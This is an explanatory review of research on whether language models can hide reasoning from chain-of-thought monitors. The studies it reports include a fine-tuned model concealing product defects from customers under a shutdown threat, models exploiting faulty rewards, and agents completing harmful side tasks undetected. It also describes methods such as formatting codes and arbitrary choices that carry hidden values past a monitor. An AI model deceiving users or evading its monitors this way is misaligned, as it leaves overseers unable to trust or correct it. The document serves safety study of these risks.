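A faulty reward can make reasoning less informative even when training does not penalise wording. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit such a reward in their outputs, while their chains of thought either followed the stated instructions or shrank to almost nothing. The researchers scored monitors by multiplying the share of hacks they caught by the share of innocent answers they passed, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25. The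 best score was 0.34, and most errors were missed hacks. The monitor did better when the reasoning stayed long and contained a draft of the final answer that it could check.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) shows that the problem can arise without any reward. It repeats an experiment in which fine-tuning on invented documents taught the open model GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that would read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found any sign of concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, but the model began to write less openly about its strategy. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. A further 700 training steps, designed to make the reasoning more informative, largely reversed this. The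 model disclosed defects honestly more often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining deception.

Leading developers try to keep the chain of thought out of their rewards, but they have sometimes failed. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses one such case, in which OpenAI discovered that graders in some of its training runs could see the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The graders were not looking for forbidden words, so the pressure on the models' wording was much weaker and less direct than in the coin task.

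### Does a swapped word count as steganography?

Karpov prefers the term ciphered reasoning for the coin-flip result, because steganography means covered writing and nothing in "Flip 1: R, Flip 2: L" is covered. A monitor could find out what the letters stand for by stopping the model halfway through its reasoning and asking it. A commenter on the companion account adds that the scheme has no secret key, so researchers could probably recover the code by studying the network's internal workings.

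Karpov sorts several other well-known examples in the same way. In one, a model assessing loan applications learned to discuss an English applicant in a more negative or doubtful tone. The 2025 paper *MONA* describes this as the model learning to encode its reasoning steganographically. Karpov instead calls it dog-whistling, since the words mean what they appear to mean and only the emphasis carries the bias. Karpov calls the invented excuses in the work of Baker and colleagues gaslighting. The excuses hide no message, because the model has already decided what to do and the text doesn't contribute to that decision.

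Karpov requires both that the text look innocent and that reading it take a special method the monitor lacks. He appeals to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A model fails this test if a second copy of it can read its code, because the developer can use the copy as the monitor. Anwar and colleagues give some mathematical support for using a copy this way. They split a monitor's error into its failure to predict what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning and its failure to judge the result. A copy of the model makes no error of the first kind. They also cite an earlier finding that the best monitor for a model trained to write steganographic reasoning was the model itself.

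Concealment always depends on who is reading, as it does in the definition that Skaf and colleagues use. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* measures it as the gap between how well two readers do with the same text. In the coin task, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the letters raise a reader who knows the code to 98% and leave a second reader at 50%, the gap is 48 percentage points, and the text is steganographic with respect to the second reader. If the second reader works out the code from the first few lines and also reaches 98%, the gap is zero and the text no longer counts as steganographic for that reader.

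This makes the definition consistent but very broad. A string filter can't detect "tumpsus" either, and few people would call a misspelling a secret code. Saying that a model "learned steganography" therefore means little without specifying which monitor it evaded. In Skaf and colleagues' three tasks, that monitor was far weaker than the language models used to monitor chains of thought today.

The disagreement is partly about terminology, and the companion account avoids much of it by treating a model's ability to get past its monitor as what ultimately matters. But the objection also matters in practice, because openly strange text gives a capable monitor something to flag, unlike a hidden computation in an ordinary-looking answer. Schulz and colleagues later found that a model that learns to hide messages and to reason in code can't necessarily do both at once.

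## Why is hidden reasoning harder to learn than hidden messaging?

Steganographic reasoning seems to combine two skills, encoded reasoning and hidden messaging. By 2025, reinforcement learning had produced both, the first in work by Skaf and colleagues and the second in work by Mathew and colleagues. To test whether a model with both skills would combine them, Schulz and colleagues tried in September 2026 to teach models all three behaviours under matched conditions. The models learned each separate skill easily but usually struggled with the combination.

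### An answer with a computation inside it

In the tests of steganographic reasoning, the model gets an ordinary request, such as a real chatbot query or a mathematics word problem, along with an unrelated multi-step computation. It has to answer the request, encode the result of every step in how it writes the answer, and give the final result on a separate last line. The monitor sees the answer but not that line. The messaging tests have no computation, and the encoded-reasoning tests have no ordinary request.

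Schulz and colleagues switched off the model's chain of thought, so it could write only in its answer. Models have limited control over their chains of thought, so a failure to hide something there might only mean that the model couldn't steer its reasoning. The results therefore apply to chains of thought by extension.

Most of the codes recorded values in the text's formatting, such as capitalization or spacing. A program could apply these codes to any existing answer, which gave the researchers plenty of error-free examples. In some runs, the model designed its own code instead. A fresh copy was then given a description of the code and tried to read the values back.

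The monitor, GPT-5-mini, had no information about the codes. In the researchers' checks, ordinary answers had average suspicion scores between 1.0 and 1.5 out of 10, while answers with digits or random words added to the front averaged at least 8.7. The cutoff of 3 for a covert answer falls between these averages. "Covert" means only that the answer looks natural to a reader who doesn't know the code. A monitor with a description of the formatting codes could decode them directly.

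The experiments use two main scores. Encoding accuracy is the share of step results that someone with the code can recover from the answer. Final-answer accuracy is the share of answers whose last line is correct, and the researchers compare it with a baseline in which the model must answer without writing any reasoning.

### Why the researchers added a shell game

One of the hidden computations was a running sum, tracked either as a remainder after division by 3 or in a simpler version with only two possible values. Because the order of the numbers doesn't affect the total, a network can add them all in parallel and skip the intermediate results. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the model used its notes.

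The other computation was a shell game with five cups at positions 0 to 4 and a ball under the cup at position 0. "Rotate" moves every cup up one position and the last cup to position 0. "Double-Swap" swaps the cups at positions 0 and 1, and those at positions 3 and 4. The order of moves does matter here. A Rotate followed by a Double-Swap takes the ball to position 1 and back to 0, while the reverse order takes it to position 1 and then to 2.

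The theory behind this choice comes from *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024). A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, and one run through them, called a forward pass, produces one token. Any problem a transformer can solve in a single pass belongs to a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Running sums belong to this class.

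The shell game probably doesn't. Its two moves can produce 60 different arrangements of the cups, which together form a structure that mathematicians call $A_5$. This is the smallest group that is not "solvable", which roughly means that it can't be broken down into simpler parts in which order is irrelevant. Following a sequence of moves in such a group is among the hardest problems in a larger class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$:

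$$\text{one forward pass} \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{TC}^0 \;\subseteq\; \mathsf{NC}^1$$

Most computer scientists believe that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are different. If they are, a transformer of fixed size can track the ball internally only up to some sequence length. For longer sequences, it has to write down where the ball is.

The theorem doesn't establish where that point lies, and the games in these experiments had only about ten moves. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences of $A_5$ rearrangements and found that a single pass could follow about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Ten moves would therefore be well within the reach of a large model trained for the task.

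Models without such training do much worse. He et al. described the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, the models were right at most 3% of the time, even for sequences of four rotations. Their version was harder than the shell game because it had 60 possible answers, so guessing would be right 1.7% of the time. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, also found that models could track objects through sequences several times longer when they could write out their reasoning. According to complexity theory, then, the shell game is a better test than the running sum for ten moves, but a baseline measurement is still needed to show what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

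### Prompting produced messages but no hidden reasoning

Schulz and colleagues first prompted eight models with reasoning turned off, including the leading non-Claude models of July 2026. They left out Claude models because these often refused the task. After two worked examples, the models had to record ten values in text about an everyday topic.

Several models sent hidden messages both accurately and covertly. With one of the formatting codes, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly encoded 87% of the supplied values, where guessing would give 20%, and its average suspicion score was 1.2. When the models also had to compute the values, almost no combination of model and code was both accurate and covert. The accurate ones used codes that the monitor easily noticed.

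The models usually got the first few values right, but the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues conclude that the models worked out the first few steps internally and then wrote the results in code, which is only messaging. To go further, a model would have needed to read a value back from its own text and use it to compute the next one.

Final-answer accuracy supports the same conclusion. In the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than with no written reasoning, and only GPT-5.5 improved with encoded reasoning. GPT-5.5 also got all 49 of its covert answers right on the two-valued running sum, compared with 45 out of 50 without notes, but it had little room to improve on that task.

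GPT-5.5 could send hidden messages from a description alone and learned encoded reasoning from a few examples, but its steganographic reasoning never beat the baseline when given zero to five examples.

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2025) found that GPT-4.5 tracked a changing position slightly better when prompted to hide its reasoning. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of similar ability, and two of them improved. However, the instructions for the code also restated the hidden task. When the researchers added only that restatement to the ordinary prompt, six of the seven models gained between 3.6 and 8.3 percentage points.

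The two models kept a gain of about 4 or 5 points under one of the codes, and it held up in a larger test. But decoding their text gave results at or below chance, so the text contained no usable record of the hidden values. Schulz and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that trying to write one coded sentence per move makes a model go through the task one move at a time, even though it never uses the code.

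### Reinforcement learning stalled after the first steps

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The hidden task was easy, a two-valued running sum with only five steps, and the prompt described the code. The reward for both messaging and steganographic reasoning was

$$R = 0.1f + a\left(1 - \frac{s-1}{10}\right)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the answer ends in the right format and 0 otherwise, $a$ is the encoding accuracy and $s$ is the monitor's suspicion score. A perfectly encoded answer therefore earns ten times as much for its encoding if it looks completely natural ($s=1$) as it does if it is blatant ($s=10$). The reward counts every correct step, so the model gets credit for partial success.

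Without a monitor, the model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately. It learned messaging to near-perfect accuracy in about a hundred training steps, but steganographic reasoning had reached only 69% by step 760, where guessing would give 50%. The pressure to look innocent can't explain the difference between messaging and steganographic reasoning, because both faced the same penalty.

The 69% figure overstates the model's ability. Its first value was always right, but its values were close to guesses from the third onwards. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would average 70%. Several hundred steps of training had therefore taught it to write natural-looking text containing two correct values, much as the larger models had done from a prompt.

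To test whether the code suited the model badly, the researchers let the model design its own, this time for ten values. Messaging reached 99% within 140 steps, and encoded reasoning reached 98% within 100. Steganographic reasoning settled between 54% and 59%, close to the 55% that a model would average if it knew one value in ten and guessed the rest.

### Supervised fine-tuning worked for some models

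With supervised fine-tuning, the model does not have to search for a working method, because the examples already contain correct hidden computations. Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models this way with LoRA, training them only on the first part of each answer, which carried the hidden values.

The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% encoding accuracy. For models that didn't reach 95%, it shows when training stopped and the accuracy at that point. Guessing would give 33% accuracy on the running sum and 20% on the shell game.

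| Model and total parameters | Running sum: messaging | Running sum: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning-30B, 30 billion | 2,100 | not by 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | not by 19,000 (50%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 35 billion | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not by 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
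| gpt-oss-120B, 120 billion | 1,000 | not by 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small, 276 billion | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Inkling, 975 billion | 1,000 | not by 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

Every model learned encoded reasoning within 200 steps. Where steganographic reasoning succeeded, the extra training ranged from 2.4 times the messaging steps (gpt-oss-120B on the shell game) to 20 times (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the running sum). The 20-fold figure understates the difference because that model's reasoning run also allowed answers twice as long.

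In the same run, the skill appeared suddenly. The share of answers with all nine hidden values correct was exactly zero until step 4,300 and still below 10% at about step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. The runs in the table that stopped early may therefore show only that the model had not learned the skill yet.

### The packing puzzle

The results were very different when the ordinary request was a knapsack problem. Given a list of items with values and weights, the model has to choose the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. It is prompted to try several random packings and report the best. Whether a particular item goes into a particular packing is arbitrary, so that choice can encode a hidden bit without making the answer worse.

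With eight worked examples and no training, GPT-5.5 kept a two-valued running sum correctly through all 24 steps, one for each packing. It then got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. The other eight models all drifted into guessing, most after the first few steps.

A long answer also gives a model more time to compute internally, which could explain some of this gain. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) measured how much models benefit from meaningless extra tokens before an answer. Across 13 leading models and three tasks, accuracy rose by at most 13 percentage points. Those tasks were different from GPT-5.5's, but an effect of that size would leave most of its 46-point gain unexplained.

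Reinforcement learning on the knapsack problem also worked. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for correctly encoding each of nine hidden values, it went from guessing to 100% encoding accuracy in about twenty steps, while its answers became less suspicious. Ordinary training would not reward a model for correct hidden notes, so the researchers ran a second version that rewarded accuracy only on the final answer, a single bit. The monitor could still reduce the reward.

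In that version, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never did better than guessing, averaging 54% over 40 steps. The larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100% by step 30. Its hidden values became correct over the same period, although nothing rewarded them directly. The model started using the code, which the prompt had described, because that helped it reach the right answer.

The model had not yet learned to hide its reasoning well. Its suspicion score averaged 5.2 and was still around 4 near the end of training, above the cutoff for a covert answer. The score was falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have produced answers that also passed the monitor.

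Few people will ask a chatbot for random packings, but AI agents make many choices that are just as arbitrary. Schulz and colleagues give variable names in code as an example and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to such choices.

### Changing one hidden value

To test whether the successful models used their hidden notes, Schulz and colleagues changed one value partway through an answer and let the model continue. For example, the running sums of 5, 2, 9 and 4 leave remainders of 2, 1, 1 and 2 when divided by 3. If the second remainder is changed to 2, a model that relies on its notes adds 9 and gets 2, then adds 4 and gets 0. A model that recomputes the sum from the original numbers still gets 1 and 2.

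After fine-tuning on the running sum, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly recomputed when the error came early. When the researchers changed the first value, only 2.5% of the later values followed the error. That share rose to 8%, 19% and 45% for errors in the second, third and fourth values, and was between 80% and 95% for errors after that. The model could apparently redo three or four steps internally, but relied on the written values for anything longer.

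The unsuccessful models also started guessing at roughly this point. The two measurements are independent, which makes it more likely that both reflect the same limit on how far these models can compute without writing out intermediate steps. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the successful models to go past that limit.

Other models gave messier results. On the running sum, 53% of Inkling-Small's later values followed the error and 24% returned to the correct sequence. For Nemotron-3-Super, which had the same training, the figures were 28% and 43%. Random guesses among the three possible values would match the correct sequence a third of the time, so the 43% doesn't show that Nemotron-3-Super could reliably recompute the sum. In the shell game, gpt-oss-120B and Inkling-Small most often followed the error, but a large share of values fitted neither sequence. Schulz and colleagues say there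 is good but not conclusive evidence that successful models reasoned through their notes.

### Four jobs in one forward pass

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because too much has to happen in a single forward pass. The model has to read the previous hidden value, compute the next one, choose a form that encodes it and continue a sensible answer to the request. The easier behaviours each leave something out:

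| | Read the last value | Compute the next | Encode it | Write the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steganographic messaging | no | no | yes | yes |
| Encoded reasoning | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Steganographic reasoning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Steganographic reasoning with random packings | yes | yes | yes | hardly any at the hidden choices |

The hypothesis accounts for the knapsack result. When the model chooses whether to pack an item, it has nothing to work out for the ordinary request, so the task is almost the same as encoded reasoning. The hypothesis would also explain why fine-tuning took so long, if the model had to build new internal mechanisms to do all four jobs together.

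An informal test of GPT-4o, *Simple Steganographic Computation Eval*, had already led to a similar guess. The model could start its sentences with suitable letters when the prompt told it which ones to use, but failed when it had to compute them from the previous state. Karpov found the same difference in *NEST* with much newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly encoded 92% of the numbers in short sequences that the prompt supplied. When leading models also had to solve a problem secretly, none succeeded more than 11% of the time on any type of problem. Leaving the table that matched digits to letters out of the prompt made no difference, so the models probably weren't failing because they couldn't remember the code.

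There is less evidence that models generally struggle to do two tasks at once. Dai and Fan had two models count long rows of identical items while doing a second task. In each model, only one of the second tasks shortened the rows it could count. The limit fell to 67% of the usual length in one model and 81% in the other, though the 81% result was hard to distinguish from a control. The other tasks had no more effect than the controls. Interference seems to depend on which tasks a model has to combine.

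The prompting results also raise a difficulty for the hypothesis. Models failed even with codes that recorded only one value per sentence, which gave them many forward passes to prepare the next value. Perhaps they need training to compute ahead, but then a crowded forward pass is only part of the problem. The fine-tuning runs with general cover texts don't resolve this, because they used codes that put a value in every word or space. Schulz and colleagues did not design their experiments to test the hypothesis, and they present it only as a possible explanation.

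### Does a larger model learn it more easily?

Total size predicted success rather poorly in the fine-tuning runs. The smallest model failed at both tasks, and Inkling-Small, the second largest, was the fastest at both, but the results for the models in between did not follow size. Nemotron-3-Super and gpt-oss-120B are about the same size, but only Nemotron-3-Super learned the running sum, while gpt-oss-120B was faster at the shell game. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also learned the running sum, although it is less than a third of their size.

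Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, learned messaging in about the same time as Inkling-Small, but its steganographic reasoning was still close to guessing when training stopped. Its run lasted only 2,000 steps, and no other model learned the running sum in fewer than 3,000. The result shows that Inkling did not pick up the skill unusually fast despite its size, but it doesn't show that Inkling would have failed with as much training as the others had.

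Size also made little difference in *StegoBench*, but that benchmark measured only whether models could encode data, with no hidden computation.

More capable models did better with the other two methods. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the main prompting tests, was the only one to solve the knapsack version by prompting, and only the larger Qwen model learned from final answers alone. The two Qwen models differ in generation as well as size, so comparing them is not a clean test of scale. Karpov's results suggest that the encoding half of the skill is improving. Average accuracy at hiding supplied numbers rose from 43% in Claude Opus 4 to 55% in Opus 4.5, but newer GPT models did worse than GPT-4.1, partly because they refused more often.

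### Are these results an upper bound?

Schulz and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how much steganographic reasoning current models can learn. They have good reasons to think they made the task easier than it would be in practice. They openly asked for the behaviour, usually supplied the code, and gave detailed feedback or complete examples. The hidden computations were also much simpler than those a model would need to plan serious misbehaviour.

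Still, a failed attempt to teach a skill doesn't prove that it can't be taught. Success can depend heavily on the choice of cover text and code. In the knapsack experiment, the same 35-billion-parameter model that stalled at 69% with a formatting code learned a longer computation in about twenty steps when it could use random packings. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that an equally convenient code for ordinary text might exist, but they consider it unlikely because the model would probably have found it when designing its own codes. However, the 35-billion-parameter model was the only one trained with codes it had designed itself, and it may not have been able to design a good one.

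The second weakness is that the researchers never used their strongest methods on the strongest models. They used reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on open models below the frontier, and tested leading models only by prompting, the weakest of the three methods. They say larger runs were beyond their budget and invite the safety teams at leading AI companies to do them.

The models they prompted are also no longer the newest. GPT-6 Astra can probably do much longer tasks than GPT-5.5 without written reasoning, and a model that can do more in one forward pass might manage all four jobs. It might also solve tasks as short as these without notes, and then researchers would have to test it on longer computations to tell whether it was using hidden notes.

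## What can models hide without being trained to?

Most of the models that hid information well were trained, or at least rewarded, to do so. Models in ordinary use were not, so it is unclear whether they can hide information when asked to, and whether ordinary training has already led them to hide it in their reasoning unasked. Researchers can test the first by giving a model instructions and scoring the results. To test the second, they have to destroy anything that might be hidden and see whether the model performs worse, because nobody knows what code to look for.

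### Messages on request

Zolkowski and colleagues tested the leading models of 2025. With only an instruction to hide a short message, the models could not get it past a monitor. They could succeed with extra help, such as a scratchpad the monitor didn't read and a chance to agree on a code with the receiver. Both make the task much easier. A private scratchpad lets a model work out the coded text first and then copy it, and with an agreed code, the model doesn't have to invent one that the receiver could decode unaided.

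Prompting tests by Schulz and colleagues showed that by July 2026 several models no longer needed the scratchpad, though the prompts still supplied a code or asked the model to design one.

Hiding a computation on request remains much harder. Karpov tested 28 models, from old ones to the frontier models of early 2026, on acrostics, where the first letters of words or lines carry the hidden content. The low success rates on hidden problems described earlier come from that test. The clearest exception so far is GPT-5.5's success on the packing puzzle.

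Refusals complicate these results, because a model that declines to hide something may still be able to. The packing puzzle did not trigger the refusals that had excluded Claude models from the other prompting tests, but Claude Sonnet 5 tried it and failed.

### A gain without a hidden computation

Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small gain for GPT-4.5 on a task in which the model had to track an orientation through 3, 5, 8 or 12 updates while answering an unrelated request. Its final answer was right 72.1% of the time when the prompt asked for no encoding, 75.6% with a code based on the first letters of sentences, and 75.5% with one based on word counts.

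Schulz and colleagues traced much of this gain to a restatement of the task in the encoding instructions. The best of their seven models gained 12.1 percentage points over the original prompt, but when the comparison prompt contained the same restatement, the word-count code did not beat it in any of them. In four models, trying to use one of the codes lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 9.8 points.

The first-letter code still gave two models an advantage. For one of them, Qwen3-235B, the advantage grew from 2.9 points with three moves to 8.3 points with twelve. This looked promising, because a model that was really keeping hidden notes should benefit more when there is more to remember.

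However, Qwen3-235B's answers didn't contain these notes. Each answer had about 4.5 sentences with a usable first letter, whether the model had three states to record or twelve. With twelve moves, a decoder recovered only 21% of the states, compared with 50% for guessing. The score can fall below chance because most sentences began with a letter that had no assigned meaning. Answers that decoded better were also no more likely to be correct.

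Schulz and colleagues also tested whether writing more before answering was enough to improve the model's accuracy. They asked it for an ordinary answer followed by the final state, with no mention of a code. It got 48.6% right on the twelve-move problems, about the same as the 49.9% for the matched prompt and well below the 58.3% it reached with the first-letter instruction. So asking a model to hide its reasoning can make it more accurate even when it hides nothing. A gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of hidden computation unless someone can also decode the text.

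### Control over the chain of thought

A model can hide a code in its chain of thought only if it can choose its words there. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen et al., 2026) tested a simpler form of this ability by giving models difficult questions along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as not to mention a certain word. The models were bad at following these instructions.

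Schulz and colleagues cite this weakness as one possible reason nobody has yet seen steganographic reasoning in a production model. Current training may also put too little direct pressure on the chain of thought, or the skill may be hard to learn even with such pressure.

Some newer models have much better control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran part of the same evaluation with every model at its maximum reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instructions 30% of the time, Claude Mythos 5 64% and Claude Mythos Preview 78%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Mythos 5.1 did better than all earlier Claude models except Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September.

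The scores depend heavily on how the instruction is phrased. The Institute found that a better prompt greatly raised the scores of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, but not of Mythos Preview. Anthropic first tested Opus 4.8 with the original prompt from Chen and colleagues, so that test may have understated the model's control. Anthropic treats Mythos 5's higher score as only weak evidence that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of recent Opus models.

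Avoiding a word is much simpler than maintaining a code, which requires a model to insert specific content and read it back correctly. Even so, the experiments with penalised reasoning showed that omission alone can defeat a monitor.

### Keeping a side task quiet

The SHADE-Arena benchmark gives an agent a long ordinary task and a harmful side task, with instructions to complete both without arousing a monitor's suspicion. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4–5% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 usually gave itself away by mentioning the side task in its reasoning, while Mythos Preview was better at writing only about the main task.

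In June, Mythos 5 scored close to zero on the same test. It mentioned the side task in almost every attempt, even though it had been told that the monitor would read its reasoning. Anthropic found that when the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, Mythos 5 succeeded 14.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 15.5%. The difference between their scores when the monitor could see it therefore came mainly from what they wrote in their chains of thought.

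For the September tests, Anthropic used a newer monitor and searched automatically for the most effective instructions. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos Preview each succeeded in 16–17% of attempts with their reasoning visible. Mythos Preview's weights had not changed since April, so its score rose because the test conditions changed. An earlier search for better instructions had not significantly improved its score, which is a reason to treat any measured rate as a minimum.

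None of this required a code. Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning even at maximum effort, and did about as well with reasoning turned off.

The UK AI Security Institute used different tasks and found Mythos 5 better than Mythos Preview at completing harmful side tasks undetected, the reverse of what Anthropic found. Anthropic thinks differences in the tasks and monitors probably explain the disagreement. Anthropic also gave models a secret password and told them never to reveal it, even in their reasoning. Another model then tried to extract it in 150 conversations with each model. No model reliably kept the password secret over long conversations.

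### Looking for a code that nobody requested

In all of these tests, the model is told to hide something. Ordinary training might also produce a code, without any intention to deceive, because English is an inefficient way to store intermediate results. For example, a model might learn to use a bulleted list for one result and a numbered list for another, then rely on that difference a few paragraphs later. A person reading the text wouldn't know that the type of list carried information.

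If a model stores a bit in the style of its lists, a paraphraser can erase the bit by rewriting every list in the same style. A model that needed the bit should then solve fewer problems. If its accuracy stays the same, it probably wasn't relying on information hidden in the wording. Lanham and colleagues used this argument in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They reworded a model's reasoning before it answered and found little change in accuracy, so the phrasing did not seem to explain why reasoning helped.

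Later models have had far more reinforcement learning, which gives a code more opportunity to develop. This training also makes the direct version of the test harder to interpret, because a model trained on its own style of reasoning may do worse with a paraphraser's text just because that text is unfamiliar. In exploratory work with Claude in 2025, Roger found that asking the model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. A similar loss under paraphrase would therefore be weak evidence of a hidden code.

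### Training on the reworded reasoning

Roger avoided this problem by training new models on the reworded text instead of interrupting the original one. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in mathematics, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. Roger then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, the version before reinforcement learning, on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases. Each copy learned to write its reasoning in the style it had seen, so neither had to work with unfamiliar text.

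The two copies were about equally accurate on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. If the original reasoning had contained an important code, the copy trained on the paraphrases should have done worse.

Several variations gave similar results. Weaker base models solved fewer problems overall, but which version of the reasoning they learned from made little difference. Paraphrasing the reasoning in separate chunks reduced accuracy slightly more than ordinary paraphrasing did. The two aren't strictly comparable, though, because Roger discarded the roughly 10% of ordinary paraphrases whose length had changed by more than a quarter and didn't filter the chunks this way.

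Roger also checked that the reasoning mattered. Models trained to answer without reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, performed poorly, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning and not just from the extra time to compute.

### What the paraphraser may have missed

The main objection to this test is that a paraphraser can change a code without destroying it. If the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one and every bulleted list into a paragraph, the distinction survives in a new form. A student model could learn the new form from the training examples, and accuracy would not drop even though the reasoning still contained a code.

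Roger replied that the paraphraser had instructions to standardise the text and drew its words at random, so it did not convert each form into another consistently. The paraphrases also looked fairly standardised. Roger thought it very unlikely that rewording had broken less than a fifth of the link between form and content, and used that to bound the effect. If $g$ is the accuracy lost through paraphrasing and $q$ is the share of the code's benefit that paraphrasing removes, then the code's full benefit is

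$$B = \frac{g}{q} \le \frac{g}{0.2} = 5g$$

Roger put this limit at about 7 percentage points, which implies a measured loss of about 1.4 points. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy by more than 50 points, so by this estimate a code accounted for at most about a seventh of the benefit. A measured loss of 5 points would have been much more worrying, because by the same calculation a code could have contributed up to 25 points.

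The bound is looser than it looks. Roger drew 1,500 samples for each accuracy figure, so chance could shift the difference by a point or two, and the calculation multiplies that error by five. The calculation also assumes that breaking a fifth of the code removes at least a fifth of its benefit, but a code that repeated each value several times could lose many of its marks and still work. However, Roger and Greenblatt found in 2023 that a good paraphraser leaves a capacity of only about 3 bits per kilobyte, which suggests that a fifth is a cautious assumption.

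Roger also acknowledged that a little visible reasoning might provide most of the 50-point gain. The model could then have room for hidden reasoning about something else, even if the hidden reasoning contributed little to the score.

### Could the student have learned the code?

The comparison also works only if the first copy can learn any code in the original reasoning. If it can't, the two copies will perform equally well whether or not a code exists.

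The fine-tuning experiments by Schulz and colleagues give a rough idea of how much training this might take. At 16 examples per step, their models learned encoded reasoning from at most 3,200 examples. For steganographic reasoning in general cover texts, even the fastest model needed about 14,400, more than the 10,000 that Roger used. The comparison is approximate because a long chain of thought offers many more chances to learn a code than a short answer. Even so, Roger's test would catch a simple formatting habit much more easily than an elaborate disguise.

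The copies' absolute accuracy matters as well as the difference between their scores, because it provides a partial check. If the original model had needed a code that neither copy could learn, both copies should have scored well below the original.

A commenter raised a different concern, that a model has little reason to hide anything in a mathematics problem. Training might produce a code if it penalised long reasoning, but the model in Roger's examples could reason at length. Roger agreed that a tighter limit was worth testing. The result was still evidence against some people's view that even mild pressure for brevity would lead models to use dense hidden codes because English is so wordy.

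The test looks for codes that a model uses routinely because they help it solve problems. It would miss a code that a model used only when it had something to conceal, which limits what the test can establish about deception.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since repeated the test on more capable models. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, it found no loss of accuracy on mathematics when paraphrases replaced the model's original reasoning. The company expects the same result in other areas because mathematics is among the subjects in the model's training that should benefit most from a hidden code. It says it has no direct evidence that Opus 4.6 generally avoids codes in its output.

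For Mythos Preview, Anthropic fine-tuned the base model on 9,000 mathematical chains of thought, either in their original form or as paraphrased by Claude Sonnet 4. The two resulting models again performed very similarly. Anthropic concludes that humans can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical reasoning.

The chains of thought came from an earlier checkpoint rather than the finished model, to save computing resources. Anthropic argues that a code would develop gradually, if at all, and that most of the reinforcement learning was already done by that checkpoint. That is reasonable, but steganographic reasoning appeared quite suddenly in one of Schulz and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, so a code might develop late in training.

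Mythos Preview's training had put some pressure on its reasoning. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) had restated its practice of not training on the chain of thought, but the error described earlier exposed some of Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward. There was also a less direct influence. According to Anthropic, the model first learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, and some of those had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The company doesn't know whether the error significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons.

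From these tests, Anthropic argues only that if Mythos Preview's text doesn't legibly mention something, the model is probably not reasoning about it step by step in the text. Any reasoning about it would have to happen inside single forward passes, which limits how sophisticated it can be. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, and it accepts that Mythos Preview can leave out important information.

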